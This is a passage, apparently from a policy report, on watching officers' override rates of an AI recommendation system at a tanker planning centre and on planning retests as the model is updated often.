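Logs can reveal the last kind of change without taking up officers' time. If officers overrode 20% of recommendations in the last check and the centre logs 200 a week, chance alone would move the weekly figure outside the range from 11.5% to 28.5% about once in seven years, assuming each decision is independent. Decisions by the same few officers are not independent, so the centre should expect more false alarms or set a wider range. A fall in overrides needs as much attention as a rise, because it may mean that officers have stopped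 checking. The Pentagon guidebook notes that people often become less engaged as AI takes over their tasks, and recommends considering tests of the users as well as the system after the system enters service.

Frequent updates will make this schedule harder to keep. AFACPO's *January 9 Memoranda Set New Direction for Innovation Data and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Pentagon AI strategy that includes continuous testing and rapid model updates. If the tanker program changed every month, full tests of 120 officer cases each would take 1,440 cases a year. The centre could reasonably use simulated officers and a few real ones to check small fixes, and save the full test for changes to the model or to how it presents its advice. It should also keep the previous version ready, so that officers can use a version they have already tested while they check the new one.
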